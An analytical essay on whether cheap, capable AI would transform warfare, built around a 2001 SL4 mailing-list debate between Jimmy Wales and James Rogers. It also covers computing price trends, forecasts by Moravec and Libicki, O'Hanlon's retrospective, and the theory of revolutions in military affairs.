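# Would Cheap, Highly Capable AI Transform War? The Price Argument and the Case That Doctrine and Hardware Change Too

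## The 2001 exchange between Jimmy Wales and James Rogers

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence reports, aim weapons, steer drones and advise commanders. How much AI changes war depends partly on its price. If a machine that can see, plan and judge costs less than the soldier or officer who now does the work, an armed force can use such machines almost everywhere. Some people think a large enough fall in price would transform war by itself, while others think weapons, organisation and the way armed forces plan to fight would also have to change.

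Jimmy Wales and James Rogers argued about this on 6 March 2001, in an email thread headed "Military applications of SI" (superintelligence). The thread ran on SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), a mailing list that the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had started for discussing the most extreme future technologies. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first message to February 2000. Rogers ran technology ventures and had spent years on an older list, the Extropians, whose members *A double feature on the Extropians* describes as techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians. Wales is almost certainly the co-founder of Wikipedia, which had gone online seven weeks before. The better evidence for this is that he made the same forecast on an early Wikipedia talk page, where he called "massively cheap machine intelligence" by 2031 a virtual certainty. A weaker clue is that his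 SL4 message has the same time-zone offset as *The path to peace* (Wales, 2001), a January appeal to volunteers for his earlier encyclopedia, Nupedia.

### Wales's argument

Rogers had written that machines able to do a soldier's work would cost far more than the soldier. Wales agreed that this was true in 2001 and replied that it would stop being true. Rogers (2001), in *Re: Military applications of SI*, quotes him passage by passage, and the argument comes to three premises:

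1. The computing that a dollar buys keeps rising for another 20 or 30 years, in line with Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years).
2. Machine intelligence follows computing, so machines as capable as people become cheap too.
3. Cheap intelligence is useful at every level of an armed force, or in Wales's words "all the way up the chain".

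Wales concluded only that smarter machinery would have important military implications, and said he was not sure how things would develop.

Wales asked the list to think about computers with 1,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 times the power per dollar. Steady doubling produces multiples of this size. If computing per dollar doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years a dollar buys 2^(*t*/*d*) times as much. Doubling every two years gives about 1,000 times after 20 years, which is Wales's lowest figure, and about 33,000 times after 30. Doubling every 18 months gives about 10,000 times after 20 years and just over a million, his highest figure, after 30. The six-month difference in doubling time changes the 30-year result by a factor of 32, so the actual course of computing prices since 2001 matters a great deal to his case.

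Wales's case depends mostly on the premise that intelligence gets cheaper as computing does, and he gave no argument for it in the passages Rogers quotes. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of running an existing program, but somebody still has to produce a program that can recognise an ambush. The assumption was common in these circles, though. The economist Robin Hanson had applied it to the labour market in a growth model built around machine intelligence, and *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) defended the model's prediction that wages could fall as fast as computer prices.

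Wales's example was a "super advanced" .50-calibre machine gun. A soldier carries it like any other gun, but it has an automatic mode, like a camera's. When the soldier pulls the trigger and sweeps the barrel across a scene, the gun times each shot to hit enemies and miss friends. The gun would need good visual discrimination and a lot of work on false positives, but Wales stressed that it would not need a full AI.

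Wales's example is much narrower than his conclusion. It concerns one soldier's weapon, while "all the way up the chain" also includes staff officers and commanders. Most of Rogers's detailed objections are to the gun, and a reader could accept all of those and still think Wales is right about headquarters.

### Hardware, operational concepts and doctrine

Rogers's broadest objection was that technology on this scale would make current military doctrine largely obsolete. Doctrine is the set of principles an armed force teaches about how to fight, and hardware is its physical equipment, such as guns, vehicles, radios and chips. An operational concept is a specific plan for combining forces and weapons to achieve a military aim.

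A machine gun shows how the three fit together. The gun is hardware. Armies commonly teach gunners to keep the enemy's heads down while other soldiers move, which is doctrine. Gunners who do this fire at hedges, windows and walls as well as at people. A plan to take a town with small teams that advance under such fire is an operational concept.

Wales's gun in its automatic mode would be poor at covering fire, because it would shoot only when it detected an enemy, and soldiers crossing a street need covering fire even when no enemy is in view. Rogers came close to this point when he wrote that troops have good reasons to shoot at virtually anything, and that a clever enemy could exploit a gun with "non-shootable" targets. The soldier could switch the mode off, but then the gun's intelligence would add nothing. For the gun to be worth its price in such a fight, the army would have to teach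 soldiers a different way to move and cover each other. The gun and the new tactics are complements, meaning that each is worth more if the army also adopts the other.

### Rogers's four replies

Rogers argued that anyone who assumes machines this capable is also assuming a huge number of other changes, because "this change in technology won't happen in a vacuum". He said other military hardware and "the concept of military conflict itself" would change too. By the time a gun can pick out enemies on its own, an army may have no use for a soldier carrying one. This reply weakens Wales's example more than his conclusion, because Rogers in effect grants that the military implications are important and objects that Wales has pictured them too conservatively.

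Rogers did not say why the other changes would come. Other technologies might advance over the same 30 years for unrelated reasons, in which case cheap AI would have caused little of what follows. Cheap AI might instead speed up those advances, for example by designing better materials, and would then be responsible for much of what follows. Or armed forces might rewrite their doctrine to exploit the AI, which would make the outcome depend on whether institutions can change. Useful evidence on that question includes how armies and navies took up the tank and the aircraft carrier, what Ukraine's forces changed to use their cheap drones, and how slowly armed forces usually adopt anything new.

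Rogers argued that materials and mechanics, rather than computing, limit weapons. He reported that the most advanced American systems then in testing, which tracked and evaluated several targets in real time, typically ran on a Motorola 68K or a MIPS R2000 or R3000, chips designed between 1979 and 1988. Engineers kept these chips because they could already issue directions faster than a mechanical device could respond. The constraints were the strength, hardness, toughness, heat resistance and strength-to-weight ratio of materials, so Rogers attributed most military progress to better materials and better mechanical engineering.

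This reply is plausible as a description of missiles and gun mounts. It is weaker as a forecast, because the old chips were sufficient for the jobs engineers then knew how to give them. Recognising that a moving object is a man with a rifle takes far more computing than tracking it, and in 2001 nobody could program a computer to do it reliably at any price. Rogers's evidence therefore shows that faster chips would not have improved the weapons of 2001 at their existing tasks, but leaves open whether cheap computing would create new ones. The physics of weapons and models of combat both bear on the reply, since a limit on how well one weapon performs does not limit how many weapons a force can field.

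Rogers argued that machines could not tell friend from enemy. Humans often fail at this even at arm's length, and certainly at a thousand metres. The enemy may be wearing your uniform. A fighter in civilian clothes may hide his gun when the machine gun turns towards him, and a machine that had not detected the gun would have no basis for classifying him as a combatant. Humans rely on a great deal of context, much of it not visual, and Rogers thought it "virtually impossible" to build that into such a weapon.

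More computing does not solve the problem with the uniform, because the information is missing from the image. But Rogers's remark about human error also supports Wales's argument. If soldiers frequently misidentify people, an unreliable machine can still be useful if it makes fewer mistakes than the soldier would, or different ones that the soldier can catch.

Rogers also objected that the gun would have to decide and redirect its barrel within a few hundredths of a second, while muzzle blast and recoil blinded its sensors and shook its optics. Part of this objection doesn't apply, because Wales had described a gun that *times* its shots while the soldier aims, and fire-control sights that work this way are now in use. Blast and recoil remain a problem for a weapon firing continuously. Rogers's last objection to the gun, that no single soldier would carry a .50-calibre machine gun, was right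 but doesn't affect the argument. Trials of such sights are evidence on the mechanical half of Rogers's reply, but the record of targeting software in Gaza and Iran is better evidence on the half about context.

**"Humans will still pull the trigger."** Rogers ended by saying that machines would evaluate sensor data, control fire and advise on the battlefield, "like they are today". He presented this as what Wales's point amounted to, and the two men disagreed less than it seems. In Wales's example the soldier does pull the trigger, but the machine then controls when the gun fires, so in practice it can prevent any shot. Both men could describe that weapon as fire control. It is harder to say whether the soldier is still making the decision, and the same difficulty arises when an officer approves targets from a list that software has drawn up.

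### Two replies that conflict

The claim that cheap, capable AI would arrive alongside other changes is hard to reconcile with the claim that materials limit weapons. The first implies that Wales underestimated the change, because machines this capable belong to a world where present doctrine, and perhaps present ideas of war, no longer apply. The second implies that he overestimated it, because weapons already have all the computing they can use and would barely improve if computing became a million times cheaper.

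Rogers cannot hold both claims in their strong forms. If other hardware changes along with computing, the material limits of 2001 may change too, so he cannot cite them as a cap on the effect. If those limits remain, much of the upheaval he predicts would have to come from doctrine and organisation alone.

The two claims are compatible on a weaker reading. Cheap computing does little by itself while something else is the bottleneck, the part of a process that limits the whole however much the other parts improve. When the bottleneck is removed, or an armed force finds a way of fighting that avoids it, cheap computing suddenly becomes valuable. Rogers did not put it this way, but this is probably the best version of his case. Wales would expect military effects to grow roughly as the price of machine intelligence falls. On the bottleneck reading, they should arrive late in some places and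 suddenly in others, and two forces that buy the same AI at the same price should get quite different results.

### What the Extropians had been saying

Wales and Rogers were joining a conversation that was already some years old. In April 2000, Westrup told the Extropians about papers that American military academies had prepared for the Department of Defense in 1995 and 1996, covering ten possible futures (*The military in 2025*, Westrup 2000). Westrup was researching a role-playing game and thought the extrapolations remarkably sound. The replies were mostly about equipment. Villalobos (2000) passed on reports of a Boeing unmanned combat aircraft half the length of an F-16, with two prototypes due that September, and of a "Jedi Vest" that gave a soldier a palmtop computer, a satellite phone and laser range-finding binoculars. Pruitt (2000) described an American project to send real-time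 sensor data to squads and individual soldiers fighting in cities, and took this as a sign that the military was preparing for "singularity-enabled warfare".

That last phrase was generous, since Pruitt described better information for soldiers who would fight in recognisable ways, which is close to the advisory role that Rogers later allowed machines. Professional planners seem to have had little interest in anything stranger. Broderick (2000), an Australian writer who joined the thread, had given an interview about the Singularity for a similar study by the Royal Australian Air Force, but found no trace of his views on its website. A June 2001 post, *Re: sim general*, gave the more sympathetic explanation that generals preparing for wars with future technology must also stay able to fight wars with the old kind.

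Few of the Extropians' comments assumed low prices. Ten days before the SL4 exchange, Jones (2001), in *Re: armed robots*, imagined nations piling up "stunningly expensive hardware" until war became economically disastrous for both sides and the bloodshed stopped. The joke depends on robots being expensive. At Wales's prices, the same robots would make war cheaper, and the restraint would disappear.

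Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had already applied the argument to military production. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he argued that general AI and molecular manufacturing would go far beyond the "revolution in military affairs" that the Pentagon then foresaw. In October 1998, Yudkowsky quoted to the Extropians Gubrud's warning that a military production system fully automated by advanced AI would cause instability "in a confrontation between rough equals". When factories run without people, a small lead in output can quickly become decisive, before the other side catches up, so each side feels pressure to strike first. That pressure is greater where forces are in close contact, at sea and in space, because the first to strike there has an advantage.

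Hanson took Gubrud to be saying that new technology in general leads to military instability. He replied that technology was changing much faster than it had a thousand years earlier, yet wars were not clearly worse. This is a fair answer to the general claim, but it does not address Gubrud's specific mechanism, which requires automated production and two well-matched rivals, conditions that no earlier century met.

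Gubrud's warning also exposes a gap in the SL4 exchange. Wales and Rogers both asked what cheap intelligence would do inside a weapon, where Rogers's materials argument is strongest. Intelligence that runs the production line changes how many weapons there are and what each one costs, even if no single weapon becomes faster or tougher.

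## Price trends: how cheap computing and machine intelligence have become

Wales put numbers on his forecast, so its first premise can be tested against prices since 2001. By 2025, the amount of ordinary arithmetic a dollar buys had grown more than 1,000-fold, passing his lowest multiple. For the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses, the increase was almost halfway to his next multiple, 100,000. The price of machine intelligence is a separate question and depends heavily on whether the buyer wants a fixed level of ability or the best available.

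### How an extrapolation works

The price-performance of computing is how much computation a dollar buys, usually measured in operations per second per dollar of hardware. To extrapolate it, a forecaster needs a starting level, a doubling time of *d* years, and some confidence that the doubling time will hold. Price-performance then grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* years, which is the formula behind Wales's multiples. An *M*-fold improvement therefore takes *d* × log₂*M* years. A thousandfold improvement is almost exactly ten doublings, so it takes 15 years if price-performance doubles every 18 months and 30 years if it doubles every three years.

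The same formula gives a doubling time from two prices. Libicki (1994), in *The Mesh and the Net*, compared IBM's personal computer of 1981, which ran 250,000 instructions per second, with machines of 1993 that ran 30 million for roughly the same money. That is a 120-fold gain in 12 years, or one doubling every 21 months. If that pace had continued, a dollar would have bought about 14,000 times as much computing in 2025 as in 2001. The formula can't show whether a pace will continue, and the price of ordinary arithmetic did not keep falling that fast.

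### Moravec: brain-scale hardware in the 2020s

Wales gave no argument that intelligence gets cheaper as computing does, but Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already published one. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he claimed that AI programs improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines. His evidence was a list of vision tasks and the computing speed each required, measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). One MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 to follow complicated grey patches, as smart bombs and cruise missiles did, and 100 to follow a road. Finding objects in clutter took about 10,000. The list helps to explain Rogers's old missile chips, which were adequate for the less demanding tasks.

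Moravec then estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain, starting from the retina, whose function he thought engineers understood. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A computer needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gave 100 million MIPS. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once a computer that powerful cost about $1,000, and he expected this in the 2020s.

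The date was later than his own trend implied. AI programs had about 500 MIPS available in 1998, which was short by a factor of 200,000, or 17.6 doublings. Computer performance then seemed to be doubling every year, a pace that would have closed the gap around 2016. Doubling every 18 months would have closed it in 2024.

Moravec was almost exactly right about raw arithmetic. His target was 100 trillion instructions per second for $1,000, or nearly $2,000 in 2025 dollars. Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card in January 2025 at $1,999 and rates it at about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second. The card falls far short on memory, with about 32,000 megabytes against the 100 million that Moravec thought a brain held. An arithmetic operation on a graphics card is also more limited than an instruction on a general-purpose computer.

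The retina calculation is still weak evidence of what a machine of that size can do, since it assumes the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the part engineers had copied. But many experienced AI researchers in 1998 found a timeline of a few centuries more believable than one of a few decades, and Moravec's forecast was far more accurate than theirs.

### Libicki: a battlefield of small devices

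Martin Libicki of the National Defense University, who was interested in what cheap computing would do to armies, used "free silicon" to mean practically unlimited sensing, processing, storage and communication in tiny, inexpensive packages. He reported that the instructions per second a dollar could buy had doubled every three years between 1950 and 1980, and every 16 to 20 months since. He expected a thousandfold improvement in 16 years at the newer rate, or in 30 years at the older one. He thought some slowdown was inevitable but would only postpone this improvement.

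Libicki argued separately for small devices, since cheap computing doesn't by itself imply them. Industrial machines tend to be more cost-effective when they are bigger. For example, a full-sized aircraft carrier launches far more planes than a small one and costs only slightly more. By the 1990s the opposite was true of computers, and chips made by the million gave the most computation per dollar. Having many units also makes a system robust. If each unit works 90 percent of the time, fourteen of them will supply at least ten working units 99 percent of the time, while a single large machine needs a complete spare to be as reliable. An enemy also has to find and destroy each small unit separately.

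For the same reasons, Libicki doubted that all this would produce robot soldiers. A man-sized machine with every sense and limb in one body would cost more and do less than a network of cheap objects. Wales's machine gun had its intelligence inside the weapon, whereas Libicki put most of it in the network. A weapon that received its target's location from the network could be simpler and cheaper. Rogers's objection about materials is weaker here, because the network can improve even if barrels and engines do not.

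Libicki expected the change to come in three stages:

1. In *pop-up warfare*, both sides have precision weapons and can hit almost anything they can locate. Forces therefore hide and keep quiet, and show themselves only to move or shoot. He thought the technology of the 1990s would already produce this between equal opponents.
2. The *Mesh* is a web of sensors over the battlefield that catches smaller and more fleeting objects as it gets finer. Libicki thought the United States would have one or two decades in which it could use the Mesh against opponents who had no equivalent.
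3. In *fire-ant warfare*, those opponents have caught up enough to shoot down the large aircraft and satellites that carry the best sensors. Millions of cheap sensors, transmitters and small missiles replace them, and tanks, warships and manned aircraft can no longer survive.

He wrote that most elements of this battlefield would arrive by 2010, though the exact timing would depend on who was fighting whom. He expected fighting in cities, jungles and mountains to change last.

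Libicki also thought that organisations first absorb a new technology into their old ways and only later reinvent themselves around it, as factories did with the electric motor. He expected armed forces to do the same. "Technology, used correctly, begets doctrine; doctrine begets organization," he wrote, and he went on to discuss a separate military corps for information. Seven years before the SL4 thread, Libicki had accepted both Wales's point about falling prices and Rogers's point that much else would change. Unlike Rogers, he also proposed a causal order, in which computing gets cheap first and doctrine follows.

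The epilogue to Libicki's *The Mesh and the Net* lists ways the forecast might fail. Nuclear, chemical or biological weapons might make conventional fighting irrelevant, although Libicki thought chemical and biological weapons were hard to use on a battlefield and expected an army to replace any sensors that a nuclear weapon destroyed. Some decisive technologies might work only at large sizes, such as microwave weapons that burn out electronics or sensors that need bulky cooling equipment. Artificial intelligence might disappoint again, since enthusiasts had always underestimated how much computing useful work required, but sceptics had also been wrong when they said a computer could never beat a chess grandmaster. Old systems also persist because people know how to use them and have already paid for them, and they keep improving, so a new system may need to be ten times better to displace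 them. Libicki still favoured the Mesh, because commercial electronics kept advancing and military rivals copy whatever works.

### What came true

Much of the first two stages exists. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018), Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution judged that precision strike, stealth and the military use of space had all arrived by 2000 and had improved since. The best infrared detectors had up to 100 times as many pixels as those of 20 years earlier, and miniature satellites had spread widely. Libicki also correctly predicted that satellite navigation and imagery, which the Pentagon had paid so much to develop, would become available to almost anyone.

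The third stage was late. Drones had changed a great deal by 2018, but O'Hanlon found that they filled important niches and generally had not displaced older systems. Cheap drones in Ukraine have since come much closer to Libicki's fire ants, though human pilots fly many of them. No armed force has fielded the millions of tiny ground sensors he envisioned.

Libicki was too confident that detection would outpace concealment. He reasoned that silicon makes it cheaper to amplify a faint signal, while no similar trend makes it cheaper to suppress one. His prediction seems to have failed at sea so far. O'Hanlon thought submarines were probably getting quieter faster than sonar was getting more sensitive. Hardly any electromagnetic radiation penetrates more than 100 or 200 metres of water, so beyond that range there is almost no signal for better processing to recover.

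The epilogue's doubt about old systems has held up best. Its doubt about artificial intelligence was reasonable for about 25 years but is now out of date. Libicki thought common sense in machines was "eons away", but current models hold conversations, write software and prove theorems.

### Where prices stand on Wales's scale

Two list prices give a rough measure of the change since 2001. That April, a few weeks after the SL4 exchange, Intel priced its new 1.7-gigahertz Pentium 4 processor at $352. The chip could perform at most 6.8 billion 32-bit operations per second, or about 19 million per dollar. Nvidia's 2025 card performs about 52 billion per dollar, which is about 2,700 times as many, or nearly 5,000 times after adjusting for inflation. Before that adjustment, performance per dollar doubled every 25 months on average.

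Modern AI mostly uses shorter numbers. A 32-bit number can take about four billion values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Trained models often work nearly as well with the short ones, and a chip can process many more of them with the same circuitry and energy. Nvidia's card performs about 1,700 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Per dollar, that is about 43,000 times the Pentium's 32-bit rate, or a doubling every 18 or 19 months. (Nvidia advertises twice as many operations per second, assuming that half the numbers are zeros and the chip skips them.)

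The larger figure somewhat overstates the trend, because the Pentium could also process short numbers faster than long ones, and a like-for-like comparison would show a smaller gain. The move from 32 bits to 4 is also hard to repeat, because a number needs at least one bit. All these rates are peaks that real programs seldom reach, and shops often charged more for the card than Nvidia's list price.

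After 24 years, we are well past Wales's lowest multiple and probably a few years from his middle one for AI arithmetic. A million-fold improvement would take until about 2032 if the faster trend continued, close to the end of his 30-year window. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it would take until the early 2040s.

### Four different prices

Wales's arithmetic describes only the price of a chip. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2022, from data on 470 graphics processors released since 2006, that operations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. This is a little slower than the comparison of the Pentium with the 2025 card suggests, and much slower than Moravec's yearly doubling.

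Training a leading model has become far more expensive. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, or roughly 1,100 times in eight years. Chips got cheaper over the same period, but developers' use of computing grew much faster than chip prices fell. Few governments could afford to train a leading model for military use alone, but they may not need to, because a developer can copy a trained model almost for free and spread the training cost over all its customers. Moravec had noticed that copying gives machines an advantage over people, who each have to learn for themselves.

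Running a model of *fixed* ability has become cheaper very quickly. In March 2025 Epoch AI compared what developers had charged over time for models that reached a given score on various tests. Prices had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year depending on the test, with a median of 50, although the steepest falls were recent and might not last. At the median rate, the price halves about every two months. Chips account for very little of that, so most of it must have come from better and smaller models, more efficient software and competition between sellers. Wales's second premise, that machine intelligence gets cheaper along with computing, therefore understated how fast the price would fall for any ability that machines already have.

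Running the best model is expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. Fortune (2026) reported just over $600 a day for mid-August, so use roughly quadrupled in two months if OpenAI measured both figures the same way. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. These figures are daily totals rather than unit prices, and they rose because researchers gave more work to AI agents, which run for hours with little supervision. The same article puts the agents' success rate at 46 percent on research tasks of several hours. Failures raise the price of a successful result. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs *c*/*p* on average, plus the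 cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

Different parts of an armed force face different prices. Reading a number plate or recognising a type of vehicle requires a fixed ability, at least until the enemy changes his camouflage, and a buyer who waits a year can get that ability for much less. A headquarters planning against another has reason to want the better model, however cheap last year's has become. Wales expected cheap intelligence to be useful "all the way up the chain", but competition may keep costs high near the top.

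### Computing on board a weapon

Most falling AI prices are for computing in data centres, where a chip has mains electricity, cooling and a steady queue of work. A weapon that must compute on board has none of these. Nvidia's 2025 card can draw 575 watts, which is trivial for a building but far too much for a rifle sight or a small battery-powered aircraft. Such devices are limited by operations per watt and per gram, which may not improve when the price per operation falls.

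A weapon could instead send its pictures to a data centre and wait for an answer. This needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and takes time that the weapon may not have. Libicki saw that radio capacity would be scarce even if silicon were free. He wanted his sensors to filter their own data and report only anomalies, because continuous video would use up the available spectrum and the batteries.

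Chips also cost more per hour of use in a weapon than in a data centre. A $2,000 chip that runs in a data centre for four years costs about six cents an hour in hardware, while the same chip in a missile costs $2,000 for a single 20-minute flight. Reusable drones and gun sights fall in between.

The biggest help is that a program can be trained on one computer and run on another. Moravec expected factories to train programs on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as any that would fit in a robot, then copy the results into robots with modest processors. Developers now do something very similar when they use a large model to train a small one. Cheap data centres can therefore improve a weapon that never connects to them, if the task is narrow enough for the small model.

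### How often forecasts of military technology come true

People remember the forecasters Moravec and Libicki partly because they were interesting, so studies that score a whole set of forecasts are better evidence. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 statements about the technology of ground warfare in 2020 from publications of the 1990s or 2000. Their five sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by the intelligence officer Ralph Peters, who in 1991 imagined a gun that would find a target and fire by itself.

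Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army each rated the forecasts within their expertise from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in the developed world had the system in operational use, on sale or in a fully tested prototype. The average rating was 0.76. Forecasts about information (sensing, command, and cyber and electronic warfare) averaged 0.87, and those about physical things like vehicles, guns and armour averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons that fire at targets in direct view, the category that includes Wales's gun, scored only 0.50.

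Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reported a similar pattern in 100 forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000. Judges thought fewer than half were good and timely, but about 80 percent of those on computers and communications came true. Albright suspected that these fields were easier to forecast because steady trends in capability and cost were already visible in 1967. The result is encouraging for people who extrapolate computing trends, and it fits Rogers's claim that materials and mechanics do not follow the same curve.

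The 0.76 is less impressive than it looks. It measures only whether a technology existed, so a system that one country has tested but no army has bought counts as a full success. Kott and Perconti did remove the forecasters' caveats, though, so that "possible if research goes well" became "will be available", which probably made some forecasters look worse than they were. Timing would be a harder test. In a study they cite that required events to happen near the predicted year, only 14 percent of forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded. The most serious gap, as they acknowledge, is that they did not count technologies that appeared but that none of the listed forecasters had predicted. Kott and Perconti again put accuracy at 76 percent or better in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025).

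O'Hanlon's review of his own work makes it easier to see what a hit rate conceals. In a book published in 2000 he had rated 29 technologies by how much they would change by 2020. "Moderate" meant improvements of up to a few tens of percent, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" meant that forces would be able to do important things they could not even attempt before. In 2018 he rated the same technologies again:

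| Forecast in 2000 | Moderate in 2018 | High in 2018 | Revolutionary in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (19) | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High (8) | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Revolutionary (2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

He left 19 of the 29 ratings unchanged, a hit rate of 66 percent. But a forecaster who had written "moderate" beside every technology would have scored 24 out of 29 and missed computer hardware, software and robotics, the three that changed most. None of O'Hanlon's eight "high" forecasts survived. The grades are his own and he calls the categories subjective, so the exact numbers don't matter much. (The two studies also overlap, since 33 of the statements that Kott and Perconti scored came wholly or partly from O'Hanlon's book.)

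O'Hanlon wrote the book against enthusiasts for a revolution in military affairs, a change in technology, systems, operations and organisation so large that earlier ways of fighting become obsolete. They often cited Moore's law and tended to assume that rockets and ground vehicles were starting to improve at a similar pace. His table is strong evidence against that assumption, because engines, fuels, armour, explosives and ships all stayed in the "moderate" row while computers were transformed.

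### What a price trend leaves out

When computing gets cheaper, buyers can spend less instead of buying more. By Moravec's estimate, general computing power grew about a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets fell as fast as prices. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) describes researchers moving from $10 million computers in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, with hardly any gain in power. An armed force could likewise use cheap AI to save money on work it already does.

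Price trends also apply to every buyer. If two rivals can buy the same chip for the same money, its price is weak evidence of which of them gains. The attacker may benefit more than the defender, or the poorer side more than the richer, but that depends on what each does with the chip.

O'Hanlon correctly forecast a revolution in computing but underestimated robotics and the vulnerability of military computers to attack. He found it hardest to foresee how several technologies would combine, and how armed forces would respond when a new opportunity took many steps to exploit. After 2001, American forces had urgent reasons to put small computers into drones, and did so inventively. They also built computers into nearly everything else they operated, without enough thought for security, and O'Hanlon suspected that this might make some of their weapons less dependable in a major war.

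## Theory: why doctrine and organisation change along with a technology

O'Hanlon found it very hard to foresee how armed forces would respond to new technology. Soviet officers began developing a theory of these responses in the 1970s, and American analysts adopted it in the 1990s. Its central claim, which is close to Rogers's, is that a new technology transforms war only if armed forces also change how they fight and organise themselves. Economists make a similar claim about factories, precisely enough to show what a fall in price can do by itself.

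### Soviet officers and the Pentagon

By the mid-1970s, Soviet military forecasters counted two revolutions in twentieth-century warfare, the first caused by engines and aircraft and the second by nuclear weapons and missiles. They believed a third was beginning, because microelectronics and better sensors would let armies find targets far behind the front and hit them accurately with conventional weapons. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the Soviet General Staff in 1977, was the best-known advocate of this view. In 1984 he predicted that conventional weapons would become at least ten times as destructive, which would bring their effects close to those of weapons of mass destruction (quoted in Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs*, 2010).

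Ogarkov linked new weapons to changes in methods of combat, unit structure and command, as FitzGerald (1987) showed in *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs*. *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, a history of these debates, reports that Soviet writers also assumed both sides would acquire the new equipment at the same rate, so superiority would go to whichever side worked out the new way of fighting sooner and applied it more widely. The same reasoning applies to AI that every country can buy at the same price.

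The Soviets understood the implications of the new weapons better than Western commanders did, but they never put their ideas into practice and so gained little from them. The West had the weapons, but its commanders saw them mostly as a way to hit the second wave of a Soviet attack.

Andrew Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that compared American forces with those of rivals. His staff noticed the Soviet writings in the 1970s and first concluded that the United States should invest more in whatever worried the Soviets. In 1991 Marshall asked his military assistant, Andrew Krepinevich, to find out whether the Soviet theorists were right. In *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), a report he had circulated inside the government in July 1992, Krepinevich concluded that they were. He thought the change was at an early stage, comparable to that of tank and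 carrier warfare in the early 1920s.

The term "revolution in military affairs" (RMA) replaced "military-technical revolution" mainly because some readers took the older term to mean technology alone. In a May 1994 memo, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), Marshall still called the revolution "a hypothesis or conjecture". He wanted 10 to 20 years of experiments with new concepts and organisations, and thought it was more important for the United States to lead in these than in technology.

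### The four parts of a revolution in military affairs

Krepinevich (1994), in *Cavalry to Computer*, defined a military revolution as a combination of four changes that fundamentally alters how wars are fought, often making forces ten or more times as effective. Applied to a small invented case, the four are:

- **Technological change.** Engineers write a program that recognises vehicles in aerial pictures.
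- **Systems.** A manufacturer puts the program into a drone that an army can buy and maintain.
- **Operational innovation.** Commanders send drones ahead to search, and keep their artillery hidden until a drone finds something.
- **Organisational adaptation.** The army lets drone crews call for artillery directly, without asking a headquarters, and creates a career for people who are good at it.

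Krepinevich held that each part is necessary and none is sufficient. The claim that each is necessary is less convincing, because the mass armies that followed the French Revolution changed European warfare enormously with very little new technology.

Krepinevich counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century, and price mattered in the two earliest. Archers cost far less to equip and train than armoured horsemen. Once infantry could win battles, even tiny Flanders could field a larger army at Courtrai in 1302 than the whole kingdom of France. But the new methods spread unevenly despite their low cost. England had built up a pool of archers over decades of war against the Scots and Welsh, and developed tactics that combined them with dismounted men-at-arms. France did not exploit the change until late in the fifteenth century.

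Cannon began to bring down city defences regularly only in the 1420s, almost a hundred years after they first appeared in numbers. By then cheaper iron had cut the cost of a gun by about a third, but artillery was still so expensive that by 1442 the French government spent more than twice as much on it as on traditional equipment. Cheap infantry had helped small states against large ones, but expensive artillery favoured large, rich states, which used it to subdue weaker neighbours and rebellious nobles.

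The defence analyst Paul Scharre gave a reason to expect AI in particular to affect organisation in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He pointed out that armies have squads, platoons, companies and battalions largely because no human commander could give orders to 10,000 soldiers one by one. If each leader can direct *n* subordinates, an army of *N* soldiers needs about log *N* / log *n* levels of command. For 10,000 soldiers, that means four levels if each leader directs ten people and two if each directs a hundred. Software that let officers direct more people or machines would therefore make some levels unnecessary, but the people who hold those ranks would decide whether to remove them.

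Past automation also gives some reason for doubt. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) says that over the 50 years that enthusiasts have been promising autonomous weapons, armed forces became more dependent on information systems and had *more* trouble with coordination.

### The CSET assessment of December 2022

*The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* (Daniels, 2022) applied the four parts to AI in the United States and China. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it on 21 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. He found that the technology was changing quickly but unevenly, and that programs often failed outside the conditions they were trained in. New systems were appearing in robotics, maintenance, logistics, cyber operations and decision support (software that sorts information and proposes actions),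 but most were immature.

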